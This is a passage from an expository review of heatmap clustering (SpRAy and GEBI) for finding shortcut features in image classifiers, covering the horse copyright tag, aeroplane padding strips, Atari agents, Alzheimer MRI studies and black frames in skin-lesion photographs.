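Clustering the heatmaps recovered it, but clustering the photographs did not. For the photographs, the largest eigengap comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. Photographs close together in this group have similar colours and scene layouts. The network's heatmaps also form one cloud, with a prominent horse and rider in the heatmaps in some parts and more evidence against the class in others.

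For the Fisher vector heatmaps, there are clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- the tag in portrait photographs
- the tag in landscape photographs
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

The tag accounts for two of the four, apparently because it ends up in a different place in each format.

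To check that the tag matters, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier then failed to recognise the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse only when they added the tag. The meadow may have helped, but it was not enough alone. These are only a few edited images, but they are stronger evidence than any heatmap because they change the suspected cause and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

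As a further check, Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted all the horse images in the test set by several properties, including brightness, the size and shape of the box around the horse, and the presence of a tag or a hurdle. For each group they measured recall, the share of horses a classifier recognises. The tag raised the Fisher vector classifier's recall considerably but made little difference to the network's.

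Hurdles, however, seemed to help both classifiers. The network's heatmaps highlight the horse and the rider's knees instead of the hurdle, which suggests that the horse's outline may have helped the network instead. Photographers often catch a jumping horse from the front and in mid-air, which makes its outline tall and narrow, and the network recognised every horse in the group with the tallest outlines. Someone who compared only the classifiers' answers might have concluded that both rely on hurdles, which is a good argument for using heatmaps. But Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report removing the hurdles from any photograph, so their conclusion that the network ignores hurdles depends on the heatmaps being accurate.

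### Boats

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the five smallest eigenvalues of each of the 20 classes to find more classes worth examining. A second eigenvalue close to zero is a sign of separate groups. For the Fisher vector heatmaps, horses had the lowest second eigenvalue, followed by boats, and then cars with a noticeably higher value. Most classes looked like a single connected cloud in both photographs and heatmaps.

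Comparing the two classifiers' precision would have drawn attention to classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, where they differ most, rather than to horses, boats and aeroplanes, where their results are fairly close.

The boat photographs formed groups by visual similarity, and the only surprise among them was one sunset scene. The network's heatmaps varied widely between images and followed hulls and sails. The Fisher vector heatmaps had one or two loosely connected subgroups beside the main group. In these subgroups, the relevance lay on the water around and below the boat, especially when the classifier had recognised the boat correctly.

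The Fisher vector classifier can even treat boats as evidence against the class "boat" where they cover the water or the horizon, and a person standing in front of the water has the same effect. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, this classifier registered strong evidence against a boat and predicted "aeroplane". The network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

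The clustering was less useful here than it may seem, because the Fisher vector classifier relies on water in almost all boat photographs, and a strategy used almost everywhere does not set any group of images apart. The subgroups contain some especially similar cases, but the classifier also relies on water in photographs outside them. An average heatmap is a simpler way to find such a strategy. For boats, it shows relevance along the bottom of the image, and Bach and colleagues had used it in 2015 to show that this classifier relies on water.

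The aeroplane class has the same difficulty. The Fisher vector classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by a plain background in the upper half of the image, especially the top left, and treats objects that interrupt the background as evidence against the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the t-SNE plot when they looked closely, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues. An analyst who examines only classes with a clear eigengap could therefore miss a confounder because the classifier uses it so consistently.

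### Aeroplanes and the padding at the border

The deep network also used a previously unknown confounder to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed it when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only through clustering.

One group of the aeroplane photographs shows aeroplanes in flight against a clear blue sky, and most of the other groups show aeroplanes on the ground, on runways or in front of airport buildings. The network's heatmaps have large gaps between several of their smallest eigenvalues, which is unusual for this network. In a small group of heatmaps for blue-sky photographs, the relevance lies along the top and bottom borders of the image.

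The padding is in these borders. For example, a 4:3 landscape photograph shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels. Padding adds 32 rows at the top and 32 at the bottom, and cropping to the central 227-pixel square leaves 17 or 18 rows of each. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, repeating the edge pixels makes these rows plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

Someone who had clustered only the photographs might well have suspected that the classifiers relied on blue sky. That would have been roughly right for the Fisher vector classifier, which does rely on plain background, but it would have missed the network's use of the strips added when the images were prepared.

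An average over the whole class had also failed to reveal the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much each classifier relies on an object's surroundings with the ratio

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box}}{\text{mean positive relevance per pixel inside it}}$$

The benchmark supplies the boxes, which mark the position of every object. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. For the network, the ratio for aeroplanes was among the lowest of any class, because in most of these photographs the relevance lies on the aeroplane. The few heatmaps with strong relevance at the border hardly affect the average, but clustering can separate them from the rest.

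Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by making the images square in other ways. They compared the usual padding with five alternatives:

- mirroring the content of the image at its edges
- cutting out the largest possible central square, with no padding
- filling the strips with a sky blue taken from one of the photographs
- filling them with one random colour per image
- filling them with random noise

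On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue least. In two of the examples, sky blue raised the score slightly. With noise, the relevance at the border disappeared, while the heatmap of the photograph itself stayed almost the same.

This alone does not prove that the network uses plain strips to recognise aeroplanes. It had trained on images with repeated edge pixels, so any unfamiliar padding might have lowered its scores. The results for photographs without the "aeroplane" label are more convincing. Mirroring, cropping and noise again lowered the aeroplane score, but padding with a suitable plain colour raised it, which unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain.

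Lapuschkin and colleagues also split these other photographs by format. About 3,800 were landscape and needed strips at the top and bottom, and about 900 were portrait and needed them at the sides. Plain strips raised the aeroplane score more at the top and bottom than at the sides, and the top and bottom were also where the heatmaps had most of their relevance. One likely reason is that a photographer who points a camera at the sky leaves out roofs and trees, so the upper and lower edges are often plain.

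The padding result is the study's best evidence for clustering heatmaps. Clustering led the researchers to an explanation they had not thought of, and their experiments on thousands of images supported it. The effect was limited, though. The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes and used the strips as additional evidence.

### Two video games

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same method to two neural networks that had learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Each network receives the last four frames of the game and estimates the long-term reward of every possible action. The heatmap shows which parts of the screen contributed to the estimate for the network's chosen action. The researchers recorded about 95 seconds of each game, which gave 931 points in time for *Breakout* and 941 for *Video Pinball*.

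In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. The network had learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball could get above the bricks and destroy many of them without further help. Its strategy therefore changes during the game, as people already knew from watching it play.

The frames split into many small groups, mostly short stretches of the game, and had a series of eigenvalues close to zero. Pixel distances can explain this. Frames from the same few seconds share most of their bricks. Destroyed bricks don't come back, so frames from different stages of the game have different bricks left, even when the network is doing the same thing.

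The heatmaps formed only two or three groups. Two eigenvalues were close to zero, and large gaps followed them. The largest group covered the early game, roughly the first 300 time points, when most of the wall was intact. A smaller group began at about time point 850, when the network had finished the tunnel and the ball was above the wall. Much of the screen has little relevance at any given moment, so changes there affect the distances between heatmaps less.

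The pinball network never used the flippers, which are meant to keep the ball in play. It moved the ball only by nudging the table, always gently enough to avoid a penalty. First it steered the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the top left and sent it through another passage repeatedly to collect points.

Here too, clustering the frames produced many small groups. The heatmaps had three eigenvalues very close to zero, followed by a gap that was distinct but smaller than in *Breakout*. One group covered the attempts at the top right, up to about point 225. The network returned to this phase near the end, after it had lost control of the ball. The two other main groups belonged to the phase at the top left, mainly between points 500 and 800, and differed in whether the ball was high on the table or lower down.

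The heatmaps followed the phases of play more closely than the frames did, but the network used the same strategy in these last two groups. Their heatmaps formed separate groups only because the ball moved up and down. Someone who did not know the game could easily have counted three strategies instead of two.

These recordings also provide less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of frames. They cover one session of each game, and successive frames and heatmaps resemble each other because they are close in time. Some grouping by time would therefore appear even without any change of strategy. The useful result is the difference between many short stretches and a few long phases, since the frames and heatmaps came from the same sessions.

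### How the clusters were judged

Lapuschkin and colleagues judged all the clusters by eye. They gave no score for how well the clusters matched the tagged photographs, such as the share of tagged images in the two tag clusters. They must have had the labels to compute one, because they had sorted the horse photographs by tag and hurdle to measure recall. Without a score, we know that the heatmap clusters contained the tag, but not how many tagged images they missed or how much better they did than the image clusters.

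The choice of classes also favours heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues discussed three of the 20 classes in detail. They already knew that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and on water, and the eigenvalues of the heatmaps drew their attention to boats and aeroplanes. They did not look for classes in which the photographs formed clear groups and the heatmaps did not. The comparison is good evidence that heatmap clusters can reveal strategies that image clusters do not, but it cannot show how often this happens.

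The 2019 work also did not compare spectral clustering with other methods. Delzer and Bender point out that it gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering, and suggest that one reason may have been the method's ability to find clusters of irregular shape. K-means on the same heatmaps might have found the tag too.

In a later study of brain scans, the clusters could be compared with each person's diagnosis. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people. They prepared the scans in eight ways, trained networks on each version, and clustered both the scans and the heatmaps. They showed the groups in detail for three of the versions. The networks' mean accuracies were similar, between 78% and 82%, but the heatmap groups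 matched the diagnoses in only one version.

That version kept the skull in the scans and reduced them to black and white. One of its heatmap groups had relevance in the skull as well as the brain, which Tinauer and colleagues call an unexpected strategy for recognising the disease. For the other two versions, the heatmaps grouped by something other than the diagnosis. These groups may still be right, since a classifier can reach one answer in several ways, but they show that good accuracy does not guarantee easily interpreted heatmap groups. Tinauer and colleagues also judged the match from t-SNE plots and gave no score for it.

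Their heatmaps were easier to compare because software had aligned all the scans to a standard brain, so the same position meant the same part of the anatomy in every scan. The 2019 examples also had features in predictable places. The copyright tag and the water were at the bottom, the padding was at the top and bottom borders, and the passages on the pinball table never moved. The Fisher vector classifier had separate weights for each area, which probably made it even more likely to learn such features, as Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest. They also proposed comparing Fourier transforms of the heatmaps instead of comparing the heatmaps pixel by pixel, but did not try it.

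The deep network's horse heatmaps are less suited to clustering because horses and riders appear in different places and at different sizes. These heatmaps formed a single cloud, which could mean that the network has one consistent strategy, or several whose locations overlap too much for the clustering to separate. The eigenvalues are compatible with either explanation.

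## When the same feature can appear anywhere in the image

Clustering heatmaps by location relies on an assumption stated in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), that images a network gets wrong for the same reason should have similar heatmaps. That paper scores units inside the network instead of pixels, but clustering pixel heatmaps to find strategies relies on much the same assumption. The assumption can fail in two ways. Splitting occurs when one feature appears in different places, so a single strategy forms several groups or none. Merging occurs when different features appear in the same place, so several strategies form one group.

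### Splitting

In the earlier example with 4-by-4-pixel images, the tag had only two possible positions. Suppose it can now appear in any of the 16 cells, and the classifier still relies on it entirely. Two heatmaps are identical if their tags share a cell. Otherwise, the squared distance between them is 2.

With 16 images, one for each cell, every pair is equally far apart. The first eigenvalue of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ is 0 and the other fifteen are all 16/15, or about 1.07. The width $\sigma$ does not affect these values, because the affinity is the same for every pair and cancels out. The only gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group.

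With more images, the positions begin to form groups. Take 160 images, ten for each cell:

| Graph | Eigenvalues | Groups according to the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 0 once, 0.92 fifteen times, 1.02 for the rest | 1 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0 once, 0.25 fifteen times, 1.09 for the rest | 16 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0 sixteen times, then clearly larger values | 16 |

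The last row uses five neighbours, following the 2019 rule of taking the logarithm of the number of images. Every image has nine others with an identical heatmap, so all five of its neighbours come from its own cell, and the graph splits into sixteen separate pieces.

One group is the right answer here, but only because the classifier uses the same strategy on all 160 images. If the class also contained photographs in which the classifier relied on a horse in the middle, the scattered tag heatmaps would be about as far from each other as from the horse heatmaps. Clustering would then group the horse heatmaps together but not the tag heatmaps.

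A finer grid makes this worse. If 300 images each have a one-cell hot spot at a random place on a 20 by 20 grid, about 47% share their cell with no other image. The nearest neighbours of such an image depend on small differences in the rest of the heatmap. Those differences often contain traces of the photograph itself, so the groups may follow background or brightness after all.

### Merging

Different features can also appear in the same position. Two images have the same light background, but one has a grey tag (0.5) in cell A and the other has a black dot (0) there. The classifier relies on the tag in the first image and on the dot in the second. The squared distance between the images is small, at 0.25, but the squared distance between their heatmaps is 0 because each heatmap has relevance 1 in cell A and 0 elsewhere. The heatmaps therefore have an affinity of 1 for any $\sigma$, and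 no rescaling or choice of neighbourhood can separate them.

Splitting is easier to correct than merging. An analyst who sees the same tag in each of sixteen groups can combine them. A wrongly merged group looks like a finished result, so the analyst has to check its images one by one to find the error. Suppose a group of 40 contains 36 images in which the classifier relies on a legitimate feature and four in which it relies on a confounder in the same place. An analyst who opens five of the 40 at random has a 57% chance of seeing no confounder.

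*Cluster Activation Mapping with Applications to Medical Imaging* (2020) gives a related example with simulated images. Its heatmaps show which parts of an image led a method to assign it to its cluster. In one simulation, five clusters differed only in the radius of an abnormality, which ranged from 2 to 6 pixels. The average heatmaps of all five highlighted the same region, but the highlighted area grew significantly from the first cluster to the fifth, so the heatmaps still contained some information about the difference. They might not have reflected a difference in texture or intensity at all.

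Coarser pooling reduces splitting but increases merging. If the 4 by 4 heatmaps shrink to 2 by 2, the chance that two randomly placed tags share a cell rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. However, any two features in the same quarter of the image become indistinguishable. With a single cell, only the heatmap's total remains, which is roughly the classifier's score.

### The copyright tag in portrait and landscape photographs

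The best-known result of heatmap clustering probably contains a case of splitting. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted the classifier's use of the copyright tag as two of its four strategies for recognizing horses, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape photographs. It is an inference, not their claim, that the shape of the photographs split one strategy in two.

The same tag can occupy different heatmap cells in photographs of different shapes. For example, a landscape photograph of 480 by 360 pixels and a portrait one of 360 by 480 might each have a tag 120 pixels wide and 12 pixels high in the bottom left corner. Both heatmaps have to fit the same 20 by 20 grid. If the software stretches them to fit, the tag is five cells wide in the landscape heatmap and almost seven in the portrait one. If it first pads them to a square, the landscape tag ends up two rows higher than the portrait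 tag, and the two have no cell in common.

Even the smaller difference could separate the formats in a nearest-neighbour graph, because links depend only on which heatmaps are closest. If every tagged landscape photograph has half a dozen others of its own format slightly closer to it than any portrait photograph, and the same holds for the portrait photographs, no link will join the two sets.

The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each area, which could in principle have let it learn the two cases separately. However, it applies the same weights to a small tag in the bottom left corner, because the tag falls into the same areas in both formats. This is less certain for tags closer to the middle of the bottom edge, which may extend into a second quarter. Moving the tag from one position to the other within a single photograph would directly test whether the score changes.

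The split did little harm here because the tag appeared in only two positions and anyone who looks at both groups can see it. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, so if it had appeared in twenty different places, each group would have contained about 1% of the class, or three photographs out of 300. An analyst could easily have dismissed groups that small as noise.

### Why a classifier's tolerance to shifts does not help

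A good image classifier doesn't solve this problem by itself, even though it recognises a horse on the left as well as a horse on the right. The reason is the difference between invariance and equivariance, which *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) sets out. A function is invariant to a shift if its output stays the same when the input moves, and equivariant if its output moves with the input.

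Many image networks combine the two. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so its output shifts when the image does. *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (2021) explains that a layer that then averages over all positions makes the result invariant. Suppose a filter responds with 1 at the tag and 0 elsewhere in the 4 by 4 image. The average is 1/16 wherever the tag is. But when LRP passes this score back through the average, it assigns all the relevance to the one position that contributed, so the heatmap shows where the tag is even though the score does not.

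For gradient-times-input, this follows directly from the invariance. Let $T$ be a shift that moves every pixel by the same amount and wraps around at the edges, and suppose that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$, because $T$ only rearranges pixels. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient then gives

$$R(Tx) = T\,R(x)$$

When the image $x$ is shifted, its heatmap $R(x)$ shifts by the same amount. Once the hot spot has moved by more than its own width, the squared distance between the original and shifted heatmaps is $2\|R(x)\|^2$, the same as for two equally strong, non-overlapping heatmaps of unrelated features. The classifier still gives both images the same scores.

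Real networks are only partly invariant. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes both full invariance and full equivariance as misconceptions. For example, many networks keep only every second value between layers, so a shift by one pixel changes which values they keep. The heatmap's pattern may then change as well as its position.

People who develop attribution methods usually want heatmaps to move with the image. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) lists this as a desirable property of explanations, and in *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed a method to achieve it for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. When they rotated an image by 5 degrees and moved it 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically, two existing methods, one a variant of LRP, highlighted different features than before. DAVE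 computes attributions for many slightly shifted and rotated copies of the image, reverses each shift or rotation, and averages the results. This made the highlighted features much more consistent.

That helps someone reading a single heatmap, but it doesn't help with clustering. The network in this example takes images 224 pixels wide, so on a 20 by 20 grid, a sideways shift of 20 pixels moves a hot spot by almost two cells. A small hot spot would no longer overlap its former position, even if the heatmap followed the feature accurately.

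### When position carries meaning

Whether this matters depends on whether a grid cell contains the same part of the subject in each image. It does most clearly in brain scans that software has aligned to a template, or standard brain, where a difference in location is a difference in anatomy.

This makes it possible to add up the relevance in a named part of the brain and compare it with another measurement. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) did so for the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Among correctly recognised patients, relevance in the hippocampus correlated with its volume at −0.56, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The paper also picked out two patients whose relevance was distributed most differently over the brain. The network had classified both as ill with high confidence,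 but their heatmaps highlighted quite different areas. Because the brains were aligned, this suggests that the network relied on different parts of the anatomy, whereas in two photographs of horses it might mean only that the horses stood in different places.

*Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) used the same advantage to test whether the relevance of particular brain regions differed between patients and healthy people.

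Close-up photographs of skin have no such template. A doctor can hold the camera at any angle, so the top of the picture doesn't correspond to any particular direction on the body. A tissue sample can lie on its glass slide in any orientation, and software usually cuts the scanned slide into tiles regardless of what each tile contains. In aerial images, a ship or a car can be anywhere and point in any direction. Rotating such an image by 90 degrees doesn't change its correct label, but it can move a hot spot in its heatmap from one corner to another.

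Most photographs fall between these cases. Horses can stand anywhere, but photographers tend to put them near the middle, and water is usually below the boat. One can judge a particular collection by comparing how far a hot spot moves from image to image with how wide it is. If hot spots of 4 by 4 cells land at random on a 20 by 20 grid, only about 14% of pairs share at least one cell. Every pair overlaps if the hot spots all stay within one cell of a common centre.

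Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, the documentation for a tool that finds shortcuts, advises against the method when heatmaps are "poorly aligned across samples". It also recommends starting with cosine similarity as the affinity. Cosine similarity corrects for differences in strength but not in position.

### Two studies of Alzheimer's disease

Two studies from 2025 show what clustering can do when positions are comparable. In the first, Tinauer and colleagues prepared aligned brain scans in eight ways. Four versions kept the skull and four removed it. Each set of four had one version in shades of grey and three in black and white, each with a different brightness threshold. Before clustering, the researchers reduced the resolution of both the scans and the heatmaps to 2 millimetres.

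Tinauer and colleagues also tested the networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives the accuracies for the three versions whose groups they discuss in detail.

| Version of the scans | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, Austrian data | Heatmap groups match the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull removed, shades of grey | 81.6% | 72.9% | No |
| Skull removed, black and white (middle threshold) | 79.6% | 52.2% | No |
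| Skull kept, black and white (highest threshold) | 78.0% | 69.5% | Yes |

The scans did not group by diagnosis in any of the three versions. Where the heatmaps did, the alignment let Tinauer and colleagues identify what set the groups apart. One group was mainly healthy people. Another was mainly patients, and its average heatmap had relevance in the left insular cortex, a region folded deep into the side of the brain. The third group resembled the second, except for the relevance in the skull.

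Clustering also revealed a pattern in some of the mistakes. For the grey scans without a skull, the heatmaps of healthy people whom the network had classified as ill formed two groups. One had more relevance in the temporal lobe and the other around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. In a collection of unaligned scans, differences in head position alone could have produced two groups like these.

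A classifier whose groups match the diagnosis is not necessarily better, though. Both the version with matching groups and the grey version without them lost between 8 and 9 percentage points on the Austrian scans. The collection also contains several scans of most patients, with 990 scans from 159 people. A heatmap's nearest neighbours may therefore include other heatmaps of the same person, and some of the grouping may reflect individuals instead of strategies.

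The second study allows a more direct test of the effect of position, because it clustered the same heatmaps before and after alignment. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used R2\* maps, which record how quickly the magnetic resonance signal fades at each point of the brain. In grey matter, R2\* rises with the amount of iron, and people with Alzheimer's disease often have more iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The study used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 healthy people.

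They trained three kinds of network on scans that they had not aligned to the template:

- Model A used the complete maps and reached an accuracy of 64.2%.
- Model B used maps without the skull and reached 77.0%.
- Model C used the complete maps, but its training penalised relevance outside the brain. It reached 75.9%.

They then clustered the heatmaps twice, first as they were and then after warping them to the template. They report groups only for heatmaps, so the study doesn't show what groups clustering the R2\* maps would have produced.

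For model C, the groups matched the diagnosis only after warping. One group contained only patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia, another contained mostly healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides, and a third was mixed. The network and its decisions were the same in both analyses, so the warping must have produced the match. The most likely explanation is that differences in the position and shape of people's heads had obscured the groups before, which would make this a real case of splitting that alignment fixed.

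Model B shows the risk of aligning everything. Before warping, its heatmaps formed several groups that highlighted different regions and seemed to reflect the outline and volume of the brain. After warping, these groups merged. If the groups differed only because of how people lay in the scanner, the merger was an improvement. But brain volume can help to identify Alzheimer's disease, and warping every brain to a standard size removes much of the difference in volume. If the network used volume, the alignment erased a feature it relied on. Tinauer and colleagues caution that such processing may obscure features that depend on position. We can't tell from the heatmaps alone which explanation is right.

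### Artefacts that stay in one place

Position can also matter when the subject can be anywhere in the image, because some artefacts, such as the copyright tag, are fixed to the frame. The padding at the borders of the aeroplane photographs is a better example. It looked just like the sky next to it, so only its position could distinguish the two. Clustering by location was therefore well suited to finding it.

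The same applies to marks that a scanner always prints in one corner, dark rims that a lens leaves around a picture, and faulty pixels in a camera's sensor. Even in skin photographs, where the position of the lesion means little, *CAMEO* (2026) reports a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in a widely used collection.

Position can matter for one feature in a photograph and not for another, depending on whether the feature belongs to the subject or to the frame. Clustering by location is most likely to reveal confounders that belong to the frame, provided that the images have the same shape and nobody has cropped or rotated them. A confounder that moves with the subject, such as a coloured plaster beside a mole, may not form a visible cluster even if the classifier relies on it every time.

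## The skin-lesion study that clustered heatmaps, images and both

Doctors photograph moles and other skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light, and a classifier can then sort the photographs into benign and malignant. *Global explanations for discovering bias in data* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) clustered such photographs, their heatmaps, and both together. It is the preprint of the journal article cited earlier for its case against shrinking skin photographs.

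Mikołajczyk and colleagues had good reason to expect a confounder. They recount that in 2019, Bissoto and colleagues covered every lesion in a widely used collection with a black mask and trained a network on the result. The network still reached an AUC above 0.73, about 0.1 lower than with the lesions visible. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The masks preserved the lesion's outline, which is medically useful, but plain black boxes gave almost the same result, so much of the information must have come from something other than the lesion's appearance. Another group had looked through images by hand and suspected that black frames, skin tone and white reflections were confounders.

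### The ruler at the bottom of the picture

Mikołajczyk and colleagues admired the 2019 results but objected that heatmap clusters mostly follow the location and shape of positive and negative relevance. Their example is a ruler, which doctors often lay beside a lesion to show its size, and which often appears at the bottom of the picture. Another photograph might show an unusual structure in the lower part of the lesion. If the network relies on the ruler in one image and the structure in the other, both heatmaps show high relevance at the bottom, and clustering may group them together. This would be a merging error, because the structure is a possible sign of disease and the ruler is an artefact.

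The researchers were also dissatisfied with clustering photographs alone, which groups them by how light or dark they are and reveals nothing about the network. A person reading a heatmap also looks at the photograph, so they proposed giving the clustering algorithm both.

### How GEBI works

They called the method GEBI, for Global Explanations for Bias Identification. It has seven steps:

1. Take the photographs of one class and compute a heatmap for each.
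2. Normalise the photographs and heatmaps. For the photographs, this includes enhancing the contrast region by region, which brings out structures in the lesion and reduces differences in white balance.
3. Use an algorithm called Isomap to reduce each photograph to 10 numbers and each heatmap to 20.
4. Join the two lists, so that each case becomes a vector of 30 numbers.
5. Apply spectral clustering to these vectors.
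6. Inspect the groups.
7. Guess which feature might be misleading the network, insert it into other photographs, and measure how the predictions change.

Isomap replaces the shrinking step of SpRAy. Chalmers' *Comparison of kPCA and PCA*, a university course page, explains that Isomap keeps only the smallest distances between items and turns them into a graph. The distance between two items then becomes the length of the shortest route between them through the graph. Isomap gives each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that the ordinary distances between the lists match the route lengths as closely as possible.

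Let $G$ be the matrix of squared route lengths between $n$ items, and let $J$ be the identity matrix with $1/n$ subtracted from every entry. Isomap computes

$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,J\,G\,J$$

and takes the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The $k$-th number for item $i$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k(i)$. The first number therefore varies most between items, and later ones vary less and less.

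Isomap's use of route lengths can make location matter more for heatmaps. Suppose each heatmap has a hot spot three cells long, with relevance 1 in each cell, at a different place along a row. If two hot spots are shifted by one cell, the distance between their heatmaps is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. At shifts of three cells or more, the hot spots no longer overlap and the distance stays at $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.4. But if Isomap links only heatmaps shifted by one cell, the route between two heatmaps shifted by nine cells has nine steps of $\sqrt{2}$, a total of about 12.7. The route length keeps growing with the shift, so location becomes one of the numbers Isomap gives each heatmap.

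Mikołajczyk and colleagues hoped that Isomap would preserve the small details in photographs that shrinking destroys. It may preserve some of them, but it starts from the distances between whole photographs, so a detail that hardly affects those distances will hardly affect the choice of neighbours.

The researchers took DenseNet121, a standard image network, and trained it further on skin photographs, including rotated, zoomed, sheared and mirrored copies. The resulting classifier reached an AUC of 0.869. They made heatmaps with LRP, two of its variants and a closely related method, deep Taylor decomposition. All four methods gave similar results, and the published heatmaps come from deep Taylor decomposition.

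They also tried seven clustering algorithms and got the best results from spectral clustering and k-means. They don't define "best", but since they had no labels for the artefacts, it probably meant the groups that made most sense to them. They set the number of clusters to four using the elbow method, which adds clusters until another one brings little improvement.

### Five runs compared

The preprint's appendix compares five runs with the same random seed, preprocessing and number of clusters.

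| What they clustered | Reduction | Sizes of the four clusters | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Shrinking | Two large, one of 14, one of 4 | Photographs poorly separated |
| Photographs | Shrinking | One large, one of 10, one of 1, one empty | Photographs poorly separated |
| Heatmaps | Isomap | Similar sizes | Photographs poorly separated, black frames in every cluster |
| Photographs | Isomap | Four distinct clusters | Mostly grouped by colour |
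| Both | Isomap | Not given | One cluster with black frames, one with most of the rulers |

The small clusters in the first row might be meaningful, since SpRAy is meant to find rare strategies and a group of four heatmaps could reflect one. They might also exist only because the algorithm was set to produce four clusters when the data had two. The appendix gives the cluster sizes but doesn't describe what the members had in common.

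Isomap made the heatmap clusters more even in size, but clusters of similar size aren't necessarily more meaningful. If Isomap turned location into a smooth scale, spectral clustering may have just cut that scale into four parts. The last three rows are the fairest test of combining the two kinds of data, because all three use Isomap. No run combined shrunken photographs with shrunken heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the combination would have worked without Isomap.

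Black frames, the dark rims and borders that some dermatoscopes leave around a picture, were spread over all the heatmap clusters. This is odd because the frames are always at the edge of the image, which should suit clustering by location, and the network reacted to them strongly. The heatmaps may have given the frames little relevance, as happens to black pixels when a method multiplies by the pixel value. In that case, the combined clusters grouped the frames together mainly because of the photographs.

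A frame is also much easier to find through pixel distances than a ruler. At the same contrast, a frame that covers 20% of the image adds twenty times as much to the squared distance as a ruler that covers 1%.

### The combined clusters and the insertion test

Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe the four combined clusters as follows:

- mostly dark lesions with a clear border
- strongly textured lesions with many visible structures
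- photographs with round or rectangular black frames
- mostly light lesions, very often with a ruler, and some with a single hair or blue markings

They welcomed the first two because these grouped photographs by how the lesion looked. The other two suggested that frames and rulers might be confounders. Colour still seems to have influenced the clustering, as one cluster is mainly dark and another mainly light, but they found that it mattered less than when they clustered the images alone.

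All of this is judged by eye. For each cluster, the appendix shows the first fifteen images in alphabetical order. This prevents anyone from picking the best examples, but file names often follow the source of the images, so images listed together may look alike because they share a source. There is no count of how many framed photographs the frame cluster included or missed.

The insertion test is much stronger evidence. Frames and rulers are hard to remove convincingly, so the researchers added artefacts to 884 photographs instead. The frame was always the same, but the rulers varied slightly in size, angle and position. For comparison, they also added red circles, which do not occur naturally in the collections. The network's score runs from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant, and the table gives the changes in percentage points.

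| Added artefact | Average change, benign lesions | Average change, malignant lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

With the black frame added, the network classified 228 benign lesions as malignant, up from 31. The paper's headline figure, that black frames turned 22% of predictions from benign to malignant, comes from this increase of 197. The frame usually covered no part of the lesion.

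The ruler changed the average score no more than a red circle did, so the test supported only the suspicion about the frame. But the circle is a poor control for the frame because it is so much smaller. A wide border in an unfamiliar colour would have shown whether the network reacts to black frames in particular or to any large change at the edge, much as the 2019 study compared several kinds of padding. GEBI also found something other researchers had already suspected, as SpRAy had with the copyright tag.

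### What the authors and others did next

Mikołajczyk-Bareła's doctoral thesis, *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning* (2023), presents GEBI as a semi-automatic alternative to laborious manual inspection. The thesis also proposes three ways to make a network less dependent on confounders. One of them, targeted data augmentation, inserts the artefact at random during training so that it no longer predicts the class.

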